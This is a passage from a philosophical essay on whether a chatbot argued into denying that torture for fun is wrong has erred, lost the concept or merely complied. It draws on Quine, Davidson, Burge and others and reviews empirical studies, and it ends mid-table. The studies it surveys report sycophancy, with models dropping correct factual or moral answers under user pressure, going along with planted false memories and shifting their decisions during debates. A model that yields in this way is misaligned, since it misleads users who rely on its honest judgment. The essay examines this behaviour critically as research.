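Evers and Streumer (2016) argue in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that the fixed points are not conceptual truths. They imagine a Christian who believes that God rewards benevolence and that no faith without this belief counts as Christianity. She might infer that "God rewards benevolence" is a conceptual truth, but it isn't, because God's existence is not a conceptual truth and he rewards nobody if he doesn't exist. Her concepts guarantee at most that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Likewise, our moral concepts guarantee at most that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Moral error theorists, who think that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts but that there are none, can accept this conditional and still deny that anything is wrong, so their denial doesn't show that they misunderstand the word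 "wrong".

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could point out that "unmarried men are bachelors" is true without adding "if anything is a bachelor." Evers and Streumer answer that a man only has to be unmarried to be a bachelor, whereas slaughter can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness. A defender of the fixed points could reply that wrongness requires nothing extra either, because the concept applies once the slaughter happens.

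They object to this reply by describing an "anti-moralist" who has a different concept, wrong-anti. It plays the same part in his life as wrongness does in ours, so he avoids what he judges to be wrong-anti and blames people who don't. But he takes it to be a conceptual truth that stopping recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If our concept and the ordinary facts are enough to make such slaughter wrong, his concept and the same facts seem enough to make stopping it wrong-anti. We can say that he should use our concept, and he can say that we should-anti use his. Most moral realists want something in the world to settle this dispute in our favour, and the reply doesn't provide it.

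In a related criticism, Stephen Ingram argued that error theorists are not conceptually deficient, so there are no moral fixed points. Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends the fixed points by replying that error theorists grasp intuitively that torturing children for fun is wrong, but that their theory stops them from acknowledging it. He suggests calling them "meta-conceptually deficient". This explains their competence with moral words, but it assumes that there is a moral truth for them to grasp, which error theorists dispute. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have kept their thesis. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are. They also commit to a full-blooded realism about moral facts, so their realism depends less on the claim that Evers and Streumer attacked.

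This dispute suggests asking the chatbot whether anything is wrong. If it answers that nothing is, including theft and murder, it talks like an error theorist, and by Evers and Streumer's standard it may still have the concept of wrongness. If it says that theft is wrong but torture for fun is not, it contradicts the conditional claim that both sides accept, which would be better evidence that it has lost the concept.

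A chatbot that says nothing is morally wrong is mistaken only if the error theory is false. Streumer defends an error theory about all normative judgments, and also argues that nobody, including him, can believe it. So he argues, without believing it, for a theory on which slaughter is not wrong. We should therefore be slow to infer that the chatbot believes what it says, even when it gives reasons.

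### Working out meaning and belief together

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson gave reasons to think that we can't always work out what a speaker means before working out what the speaker believes. So we may not be able to establish what the chatbot means by "wrong" before we establish what it believes about torture.

Davidson imagines that he and a friend are watching a ketch sail by when the friend remarks on the handsome yawl. Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch, rather than having misjudged the position of the mast. People accept a sentence partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe, so we can interpret the same remark differently if we also change which beliefs we attribute to the speaker.

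Quine took this further in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to learn a language with no dictionary or interpreter. When a rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai". This could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since whenever one is present so is the other. The linguist can ask more questions, but has to translate words such as "same" and "part" to do so, and can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting how those words are translated. Quine thought two linguists could write translation manuals that conflicted but both fitted everything the speakers were disposed to say. In his view, neither linguist would be missing a fact about what the speakers meant, because no such fact exists.

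Quine's advice that a translation is probably at fault if it makes people say something absurd also supports the concept loss reading. He said that a logician who appears to accept a contradiction has only changed the subject. However, Quine rejected any sharp division between truths of meaning and truths of fact, so he could not have accepted moral fixed points as Cuneo and Shafer-Landau understand them. He would also not have expected a sharp answer to whether the chatbot changed what it meant or what it believed.

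Davidson's method for interpreting a stranger from scratch, "radical interpretation", relies on a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most plain matters and looks for meanings that make this so. Davidson compared choosing between two equally good interpretations to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. A temperature of 68 degrees Fahrenheit is also 20 degrees Celsius, and both readings are correct. If error and concept loss were related in this way, they would be two ways of describing the same facts about the chatbot. We would go wrong only by mixing them, for instance by taking the meaning from one and the belief from the other.

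Davidson's interpreter, however, must first know which sentences the speaker holds true. We can often tell this with an ordinary stranger, but the compliance and persona readings put it in doubt for the chatbot. We can compare error with concept loss only if we suppose that the chatbot holds true what it wrote on the fifth turn.

### Two schemes for the same conversation

On the first scheme, "wrong" means the same throughout the conversation. The chatbot believes on the first turn that torture for fun is wrong, and by the fifth it believes that it isn't. Its last sentence is false, assuming the error theorists are mistaken.

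On the second scheme, "wrong" has shifted by the fifth turn to mean something like "forbidden by a convention that all societies share". If it meant only "forbidden by a convention", the chatbot's last sentence would be false, since many societies forbid torture for fun. Roman crowds enjoyed watching people die in the arena, so it is plausible that no convention against it is shared by all societies. If so, the chatbot's last sentence is true and consistent with its first, in which "wrong" had its ordinary meaning.

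Both schemes fit all five turns. To separate them, we could make copies of the conversation up to that point and put one question to each copy, so that no answer influences another. (Nobody could do this with Juliet.)

| Question after the fifth turn | First scheme: same meaning, false belief | Second scheme: new meaning, true belief |
|---|---|---|
| If every society adopted a rule against whistling, would whistling be wrong? | No, or not for that reason alone | Yes |
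| If every society came to forbid torture for fun, would it be wrong then? | Still no | Yes |
| Was your first answer a mistake? | Yes | No, it was about something else |
| Do you disagree with people who call torture for fun wrong? | Yes | Only if they mean a shared convention |
| Is it wrong to read a friend's diary in secret? | Yes, unless the user's arguments have spread to this case too | No, since not every society has such a convention |

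Suppose the chatbot goes on condemning ten other acts, such as reading diaries and jumping queues. On the first scheme, it has ten ordinary beliefs and one strange one. On the second, it is right about torture but mistaken about diaries and queues, because it believes in worldwide conventions that don't exist. Charity therefore favours the first scheme across the whole conversation, although it seemed to favour the second for a single sentence.

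If the chatbot says instead that nothing is wrong, the second scheme gives it more true beliefs. But Davidson came to stress that interpreters should attribute errors they can explain, rather than simply as few errors as possible. This error is easy to explain, since the user argued the chatbot into it. The user's claim that moral words only express feelings doesn't support his conclusion. Someone who accepts that claim can still say that torture is wrong, because they disapprove of torture. Philosophy students often make this mistake, and their teachers don't conclude that the students mean something else by "wrong".

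Some ties would remain after all these questions, because a defender of the second scheme can reinterpret other words too. If the chatbot says that its first answer was a mistake, perhaps "mistake" now means "something I would no longer say". With enough such changes, the scheme will fit any set of answers. Quine would allow that such a scheme is clumsy but deny that this makes it false. Anyone who thinks simpler explanations are more likely to be true has a reason to reject it, just as we reject a theory in physics that its supporters can save only by adding exceptions.

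Even if the second scheme did better, there would be no exact answer to what "wrong" had come to mean. "Forbidden everywhere" and "forbidden by every recorded society" might fit equally well. There might also be no fact about whether the meaning shifted when the chatbot hedged on the fourth turn or when it gave way on the fifth. As in the keycard example, only the details would be unsettled, and it would still be true that the word had changed its meaning.

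A more serious problem would arise if the answers fitted neither column. The chatbot might say that a worldwide rule would make whistling wrong, but also that its first answer was a mistake. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, several copies might also answer the same question differently. Quine's indeterminacy arises because two schemes fit too well, whereas here both would fit badly. The chatbot would have no steady use of "wrong" for an interpreter to capture, much as Tumulty thinks Juliet has no settled belief. Looking inside the model wouldn't necessarily help, since an internal signal that reversed along with the chatbot's words might track either wrongness or what people happen to condemn.

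### Reasons to think that "wrong" kept its meaning

Several philosophers would say that the two schemes were never equal, because something other than the chatbot's own answers determines what it means. Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He tells his doctor that it has now spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts this. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, rather than a true belief involving a private concept that also covered thighs. In a community that used "arthritis" more broadly, a man with the same internal history would have had a different concept and no false belief.

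By this reasoning, the chatbot's "wrong" has its ordinary English meaning, and the second scheme is mistaken. But Burge's patient is willing to be corrected by people who know better, whereas the chatbot may accept any correction from anyone. If the next user told it that "wrong" means "forbidden everywhere", it might agree to that too, and then it would be deferring to whoever was typing rather than to English speakers. The patient's mistake also concerns an unusual case, while torture for fun is as central a case of wrongness as any. Burge himself thought this reasoning had limits. If somebody says he had orangutan for breakfast and plainly means a fruit drink, we don't conclude that he has a false belief about apes.

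Timothy Williamson goes further than Burge. He argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that a person can understand any sentence without accepting it. One of his characters, Peter, rejects "every vixen is a vixen" because he thinks that a sentence beginning with "every" is true only if there are things of the kind it mentions, and he has read on the internet that there are no foxes. His view of logic is unusual and his belief about foxes is absurd, but he speaks English as well as we do and can argue his case with other speakers. Peter reasons rather like Evers and Streumer's error theorist, who rejects "slaughter is wrong" because she thinks there is no wrongness. Williamson holds that understanding a word means taking part in the practice of using it, and that a speaker's competence elsewhere can make up for an odd view on one point.

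If Williamson is right, the chatbot's denial can't show by itself that it has lost the concept, however obvious the claim it denies. We have to look at how it uses "wrong" in general, and an ordinary model uses the word fluently on thousands of subjects. This strongly supports the error reading over concept loss. It is a weaker argument against indeterminacy, because Williamson gives no rule for how much competence is enough to have the concept, and a model could meet only some of his requirements.

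R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers Na had been reading, offers another reason to think that the meaning stayed the same. He imagined a missionary among cannibals whose word for what they most admire applies to bold warriors with large collections of scalps. Hare thought the missionary is right to translate the word as "good" because the cannibals use it to commend people, even though he would never commend the same ones. By this test, if the chatbot still uses "wrong" to condemn, the word has kept its meaning and the chatbot simply doesn't condemn torture. Evers and Streumer describe their anti-moralist as having a different concept from ours, but on Hare's view he would have our concept and dreadful opinions. So philosophers can face a choice between concept loss and error even about an invented character whose dispositions they have stipulated.

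David Lewis proposed another way to break ties. Some properties, such as being made of copper, mark real similarities between things. Others group things arbitrarily, such as being either a copper thing found before noon or a wooden thing found after it. Lewis called the first kind more "natural" and thought that, among interpretations that fit a speaker's use of words equally well, the correct one assigns more natural meanings. This is a good reason to dismiss "undetached rabbit part", but it doesn't clearly decide between the two schemes for the chatbot. A moral realist will think that wrongness marks a real similarity between cruel acts. Someone who doubts this may find "forbidden by every society" more natural, since an anthropologist could at least study it. We would have to settle much of the argument between the chatbot and its user before we could use Lewis's test to interpret the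 chatbot.

### Whether a model has a concept to lose

All this assumes that the chatbot's words mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that they don't, because words on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and language models have no such intentions. If they are right, the chatbot had no concept of wrongness to lose and expressed no belief about torture on either the first turn or the fifth.

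Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say she said something false, because she meant the animal, even though her listeners would naturally have taken her to mean the sports equipment. They then extend the point to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker's attitudes must connect it to the conventions of a particular one. These attitudes need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal that explains why she says "bat".

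Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how models work. Software first splits text into tokens, which often don't correspond to words or meaningful parts of words, and gives each token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Models of the same general kind can process images or protein data, and they argue that nothing in a model indicates that its numbers stand for language. It learns only which tokens tend to occur together, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

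This part of the argument is weaker than the first. "Bat" has the same number in every sentence when the text enters the model, but the activations in later layers also reflect the earlier text, so "bat" after a sentence about caves can end up with very different activations from "bat" after one about cricket. Training on prediction also doesn't show that a model represents nothing else, as the Othello experiment illustrates. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that activations are only more numbers, open to many interpretations. But one could say something similar about the firing of Sita's neurons, and they don't conclude that she means nothing.

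Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen would not require intentions, because they argue that words can get their meaning from their history in a community. In a version of their example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. A model trained on text that mentions Peano might refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. If Lucy decides to call her pet aardvark Peano, she isn't referring to the mathematician when she calls it by that name, whatever the name's history.

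In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) show how a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because the original page did. They call this derivative meaning. Copying single words at random isn't enough to make a meaningful sentence, even if the result happens to look like one. But a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's date of birth and replaces his name with another from its data might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful, because the program preserves the structure of the original sentence. They suggest that language models preserve a more general feature of their training text, that it makes sense, so a model trained on gibberish would produce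 gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical patterns, so a model would have turned out the same if the words in its training text had occurred in the same order but meant something entirely different. This is true, but a photocopier would also produce the same page if the words on it had meant something different, and they accept that photocopies usually have meaning. They add that a photocopier preserves the meaning of its original, whereas a careless copyist may destroy it. Whether a model's words have meaning then depends on whether the model preserves enough of the meaning in its training text. It plausibly does for a common word such as "wrong", which models use much as the people who wrote that text did.

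Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers only pretend that a model's sentences have meaning. They compare these sentences to a trail an ant leaves in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. We can give the trail an "ersatz" meaning by treating it as a sentence, and doing the same with a chatbot's output is often a good way to learn things. When a chatbot outputs "a bat is a mammal that can fly", we should take "bat" to mean the animal, because then we learn something true. If we followed this advice on the fifth turn of the torture exchange, we might choose the second scheme, since it makes the model's sentence true. But a reader who took that sentence as moral guidance could be badly misled, so even on this view the best interpretation would depend on what the reader wanted it for.

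Derivative meaning also fits the error reading badly, at least as that reading is usually understood. If the chatbot is like a photocopier, its last sentence may be false in plain English although the chatbot believes nothing. Derivative meaning also complicates the concept-loss reading. Lederman and Mahowald count the user's prompt among the texts from which a model's words can inherit their meaning. If the user has been using "wrong" to mean "forbidden by every society", the chatbot's "wrong" might inherit that meaning instead of the one in its training text. The sentence could then change meaning without the chatbot losing a concept, because it had none of its own.

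Lederman and Mahowald doubt that derivative meaning explains everything models do. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about their life. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the model probably did not copy that reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt, so the reference does not depend on the user's intentions.

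Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model intended the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. For interpretationists, the success of this explanation is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald say that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have beliefs, though they don't claim that interpretationism is true. A sceptic can still insist that the name refers to nobody, but must then deny that an apparently meaningful text means anything.

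A model that can give a new name a meaning mid-conversation could presumably also give an old word a new meaning. But GPT-4 came up with "Marion Starlight" because a user asked for an invented name, and it then used the name consistently. In the torture exchange, nobody asks for a new meaning of "wrong", and the chatbot doesn't announce one. We would have little reason to think it had stopped talking about wrongness unless its answers about whistling and worldwide rules fit the second scheme.

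## Moral opinions changed by debate, and whether conduct changes with them

If "wrong" keeps its ordinary meaning throughout the torture exchange, a dispositionalist would ask whether the chatbot's advice and decisions changed along with its words.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a view and a decision, had them debate or read about the subject, and then asked for both again.

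### Ten rounds of argument

Geng and colleagues ran debates between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and DeepSeek V3.1. They paired models from different families and ran each pair three times on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were requests that one model answered and the other refused. For the dilemmas, they took 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had models write a story around them, with the instruction to "avoid an obviously correct answer". In one story, street artists plan a loud performance against surveillance. They have a permit to assemble, but a backlog has delayed their permits for amplified sound and projections. The neighbours complain about noise, and the artists can't afford to reschedule.

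In the debates, the two models began with opposite views and could argue however they liked. In the persuasion trials, one model tried to change the other's answer using a single kind of appeal, such as information, shared values or empathy. Debates and trials both lasted up to ten rounds, and neither model played a character.

To measure stated belief, Geng and colleagues had the model choose between two statements, for example that the city should let the performance go ahead with monitoring, or that it should enforce the permit rules. The model had to give a reason and was not allowed to hedge. To measure conduct, they told the model it was the city official and asked what it would decide. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which statement the decision fitted. The table gives the share of trials in which each measure changed. The persuasion columns are for appeals to information.

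| Model | Debate: stated view | Debate: conduct | Persuasion: stated view | Persuasion: conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

These figures combine the dilemmas with the safety queries, so we can't tell from them how often a model changed a moral opinion. Geng and colleagues also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100. After a debate, GPT-5 had moved an average of 29 points from its first position, and the others 13 to 19. Across persuasion trials of two to ten rounds with GPT-5 and Claude, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while conduct kept changing as the conversation got longer.

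Six models also read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views and 23.3% of its conduct, while GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated views and 10.1% of its conduct. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to the questions did not consistently reduce the change, so the reading seems to have had a general effect on the models rather than working through the passages about each question.

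For these political questions, the models acted by using software tools. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint, where it could list applicants, inspect their documents and record a decision. It turned away an applicant who had no documents, and the judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls. But the rules require papers, so someone who favours open borders might make the same decision in that job. A single act of this kind is therefore poor evidence of what anyone believes about immigration.

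### How far words and conduct moved together

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in conduct often reflect changes in stated belief, but that the two are partly misaligned. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of debate trials and its conduct in 40.6%. If stated views and conduct were measured in the same trials, GPT-5 changed its stated view but not its conduct in at least 14% of them, and Claude changed its conduct but not its stated view in at least 15%.

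The real mismatch could be much larger. In the debates, each model's two percentages add up to less than 100, so its words and conduct may never have changed in the same trial. Only GPT-5's persuasion figures add up to more than 100 (116), so its words and conduct changed together in at least 16% of those trials. We can't tell from the totals whether a model that switched to the artists' side in words also decided in their favour.

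The moral half of this comparison has a further weakness, because the "conduct" is just more words. In the example that Geng and colleagues give, the model approves the performance subject to a cap on decibels, volunteer marshals, an insurance requirement and a report within ten days, but its decision affects no one. Such a detailed answer is more evidence of the model's opinion than a bare yes or no, but it doesn't show how the model would act if its decision had real consequences.

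### A persuaded agent at unrelated work

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do beyond describing a decision. They used agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. They asked an agent for its view on a contested subject, such as climate geoengineering research, argued for the opposite view and asked it to commit to that view in its own words. Then they gave it unrelated work, either writing a program or researching a topic such as how to quit smoking. A second group of agents had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns, and a third had no conversation.

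In the web research, agents that had heard the argument worked 56% longer and visited 16% more sites than those that had the neutral conversation. The difference in time was smaller compared with a third group, which had no conversation. Agents worked for an average of 96 seconds after persuasion, 61 after neutral conversation and 83 after no conversation. On the programming task, the averages were 25, 51 and 21 seconds. In both tasks, average working time differed more from the no-conversation group after the neutral conversation than after persuasion.

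Jeong and colleagues also found broadly similar changes in agents that had adopted the new opinion and agents that had resisted it, and the more persuadable agents did not reliably change more. So an earlier conversation can affect how an agent works, but there is little sign that it does so by giving the agent a new belief. A dispositionalist wouldn't expect the new belief to have this effect, since someone who turns against geoengineering has no reason to write programs differently. Asking the persuaded agent to draw up a budget for climate research would be a more informative test.

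### Pressure towards right answers and wrong ones

A model that starts with a wrong answer should accept correction, so giving way is not always a fault. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, therefore pushed nine models toward both right and wrong answers. They put a note above each question claiming that experts, or most respondents, favoured one of its two options. The notes gave no reasons, so they applied only pressure. The 1,000 factual questions came from two standard tests, and the 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments with labelled answers.

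Kim and Flanigan measured how often a model switched answers when a note recommended the option it had not chosen. The harmful compliance rate is how often it switched away from the labelled answer, and the beneficial compliance rate is how often it switched to the labelled answer. They define compliance asymmetry as the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate, so a value above 1 means the model follows good advice more readily than bad.

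With the most strongly worded notes, models followed helpful notes on factual questions 40.2% of the time on average and misleading ones 31.8% of the time. The asymmetry, which is each model's ratio of the first rate to the second, averaged 1.58. On moral questions the rates were 36.8% and 37.1%, and the asymmetry averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell helpful notes from misleading ones on facts but not on morals. Their conclusion about facts holds for the more capable models, such as GPT-4o, which was three times as likely to follow a helpful note as a misleading one. But three of the nine models followed misleading notes more often than helpful ones even on factual questions.

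The moral half has a more serious problem. Before they saw any note, the models gave the labelled moral answer 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Both compliance rates measure how often a model leaves its first answer when a note recommends the other option, and they differ only in whether that first answer matched the label. If the labels match a model's answers only by chance, they split those answers into two random groups, and the two rates will be about equal however well the model understands morality.

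The models' answers were not random. Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that at least seven of the nine models agreed on about two thirds of the moral questions, whereas nine coin flips would agree that closely only 18% of the time. But the answers they agreed on matched the labels only about half the time. Perhaps the models share moral views that the labels don't capture, or perhaps they share a habit such as favouring the first option. Either way, an asymmetry near 1 doesn't show that the models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

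Kim and Flanigan also had models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, and classified 500 cases in which a model followed a misleading note. In 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right answer and the model then gave the wrong one. That looks like compliance by a model that kept its original belief. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases, while in 82% the note had affected the reasoning itself. One model reasoned that people at work commonly accept staying up late to help the boss, and that this suggests it is morally acceptable. This looks more like error, although a model that was complying with the note could also produce a bad argument for it.

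### Whether there was a settled view to abandon

A debate can change a model's moral opinion only if the model had one to begin with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how stable models' moral verdicts are before any debate. They asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When a model judged the same post three times, its verdicts were inconsistent in 8.3% of cases on average. Trivial edits to the post changed about as many verdicts (7.5%), but retelling the quarrel from a different point of view, for instance as a story in the third person, changed 24.3%.

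A change of verdict could be reasonable when a story told by one of the parties is retold neutrally, because the retelling removes the suspicion that he has left something out. That reason doesn't apply when van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only how they asked for the verdict. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and leaving them out, so that the model just responded to the post, changed 55%. Models blamed the narrator in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict before explaining it, but in only 9% when left to respond freely.

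Across the changes to the text, a verdict of "no one at fault" changed to another verdict 54% of the time, compared with only 8.9% for a verdict that the other person was at fault. If a user argues a model out of a "no one at fault" verdict, the model may never have believed it.

A model can be almost certain to give a particular answer to one wording of a question without having a firm opinion on the question. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and several put nearly all their probability on one point. But when Wang and Koch reworded a sample of the dilemmas, a model's most probable answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50% to 75% of the sampled dilemmas.

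Wang and Koch also planted false memories by telling models that they had previously given an answer they had not favoured. Three older models went along with this in 80% to 100% of trials, and five newer ones in 12% to 42%. Wang and Koch then argued for each model's real first answer while repeating the false memory. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the planted answers. So a model that defends its position under pressure may only be defending whatever the context window records as its own.

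Asking a model the same question again is a weak test of whether it has a settled view. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine models sorted texts into categories such as safe and unsafe, mostly in cases that the researchers expected to be uncertain. Repeating the question or making meaningless changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Scripted pushback altered 25% to 71%, and pushback from another model that adapted its arguments altered 62% to 91%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest when asked again, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

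### Compliance, a half-changed belief or no belief

In some of Geng and colleagues' trials, GPT-5 changed its stated view but not its decision. It may have kept its old belief and told its opponent what they wanted to hear, or it may have adopted the new view only in some respects, which would make it one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases. It may also never have had enough of a pattern on either side to count as believing anything about the street artists.

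The results count against a narrow version of compliance, in which pressure affects only the opinions a model states when asked. Every model changed its decisions in at least 17% of trials, and Claude changed its decisions more often than its stated views. Some of these changes would probably have happened without debate, since models sometimes change an answer when asked again. But the two studies that measured this found it in at most 13% of cases. Free-form decisions may vary more than simple verdicts, however.

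Compliance could still explain both the model's stated opinion and its decision. The opponent's arguments were still in the context window when the model decided, so a model that tends to please people could have chosen what its opponent would like. A person held at gunpoint may likewise change what he does as well as what he says, without changing his mind. To test for this, someone would have to let the model finish the debate and then have a different person ask for help with a related problem, without hinting at the answer they wanted.

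A complete change of mind should change both what a model says and what it decides, so it doesn't fit all the trials either. Someone who thinks the debate completely changed GPT-5's mind could blame the measurements, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than half of the verdicts in their study just by no longer asking for one. But a dispositionalist can't easily give this reply, because if a model's opinion depends on whether we offer it two statements or ask it to decide as an official, the model lacks much of the pattern that makes up a belief on this view.

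The data are consistent with both a half-changed belief and the absence of any determinate belief. To tell these apart, we would need separate results for each dilemma, with several kinds of conduct and many repetitions. Suppose a model that had debated the street artist dilemma always said that the city should stop the artists, but always helped them when they asked for advice. It would have a definite mixture of dispositions, even if there were no answer to which side it believed. If its words and advice instead varied from one copy of the conversation to the next, an interpreter would find no pattern in either.

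### Contested dilemmas and plain moral truths

None of these six studies separately tests basic moral truths, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. Geng and colleagues deliberately avoided questions with obvious answers, Wang and Koch chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, and Jeong and colleagues used controversial claims. The Reddit posts are about everyday quarrels, and *Jagged Judges* is about classifying texts. Kim and Flanigan's questions come closest because ETHICS includes commonsense morality. But they don't separate the plain cases from the rest, and the problem with their labels would make separate results hard to interpret.

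Some of the findings suggest that models would hold on to a plain moral truth more firmly. The Reddit verdicts that changed least were those that put the blame squarely on the other person. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of change that needed little computation was how strongly a panel of models had agreed on a verdict at the start, and models would presumably agree about torture. Wang and Koch found that models moved much less when the argument was for a distant position than when it was for one near their own, and "not wrong" is about as far from "wrong" as an answer can be.

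But Wang and Koch's models were given only one argument for each position. The chatbot in the torture exchange hedges before it gives in, and a user might move a model to a very different position through a series of small changes. Relying on how steady a model's first answer is would also be rash, given what happened to Claude 4.6 Opus.

An experiment on a plain moral truth would have a great advantage over these dilemmas, because the experimenter could first establish that the model had a settled view. For example, the experimenter could check that the model condemned cruelty for fun in every wording, from every point of view, in its advice and in the stories it wrote. If the model then denied that such cruelty was wrong, the experimenter could repeat these checks to see how much of the earlier pattern remained.

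## A correct answer dropped when the user disagrees

Researchers have already run such experiments on plain facts, where they can first check that a model reliably gives the right answer. Suppose a model correctly answers a chemistry question with "helium", the user objects, and the model switches to "hydrogen". It would be far-fetched to say that the model no longer means helium by "helium". The persona reading is still possible, since an agreeable assistant is also a character, but nothing in a quiz question prompts the model to adopt a new one. The remaining question is whether the model now believes the answer is hydrogen (error) or still believes it is helium and goes along with the user (compliance).

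### How often models drop an answer they knew

Current models rarely give in on facts that anyone could look up. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models from eight developers with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the model first answered a question without pressure. The user then insisted on a wrong answer three times, in some versions adding a fallacy or a show of emotion. By the last turn, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about simple factual questions and 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles.

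The puzzles list clues about, say, which neighbour owns which pet. Yang and colleagues measured how hard it was to check the user's answer by counting the fewest clues that together rule it out. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48% when it took 12 or 16. So in many of these conversations the model may not have been able to tell that the user was wrong.

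To find out whether a model had known the answer, the researchers looked at its replies before any pressure in the other twelve versions of the same conversation. They counted a puzzle as one the model could solve if at least 80% of these replies were right, and as one it couldn't if at most 20% were. Models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. Compliance is a poor explanation for the second figure, since there is little sign that the models had a belief about those puzzles to keep. With reasoning set to its maximum, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, could solve nearly all the puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer in about 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems.

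Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, use a quicker version of the test. They ask a multiple-choice question once, then object to the model's answer without proposing another. A model that drops a right answer counts as sycophantic, and one that drops a wrong answer counts as uninformed. Across six languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped 21% of its right answers to questions about common misconceptions and 23% of those to academic questions. The figures were 35% and 42% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and 49% and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B.

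These rates are far above 1.3% partly because the questions are harder and two of the three models are small and old. The measures also differ, since Pokharel and Agrawal count any change of answer, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only a change to the answer the user had named. The wording of the objection also mattered. GPT-5.4 mini dropped 48% of its right academic answers when told that they were incorrect and that it should reconsider, but only 14% when the user doubted the answer and asked whether it was sure. The first wording is partly an instruction to give a different answer, so a model that changes its answer may just be following that instruction.

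A single correct answer is also weak evidence of knowledge. Llama got half of the academic questions right. If it knew some of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it knew the answers to only a third of the questions, and one in three of its correct answers was a lucky guess. By the same calculation, about one in twelve of GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers was a lucky guess.

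Both tests show what a model could do before the user objected, but they don't show what happened inside a model that knew the answer and still dropped it.

### Moving activations from one run to another

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Sixing Chen and colleagues examined the internals of three small open models, whose weights anyone can download and whose activations anyone can read and alter. Most of their reported results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

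They gave the models science questions with four options and made them answer at once, by ending each prompt with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (". Each question came in three forms:

| Prompt | What the user adds | Label on "helium" | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
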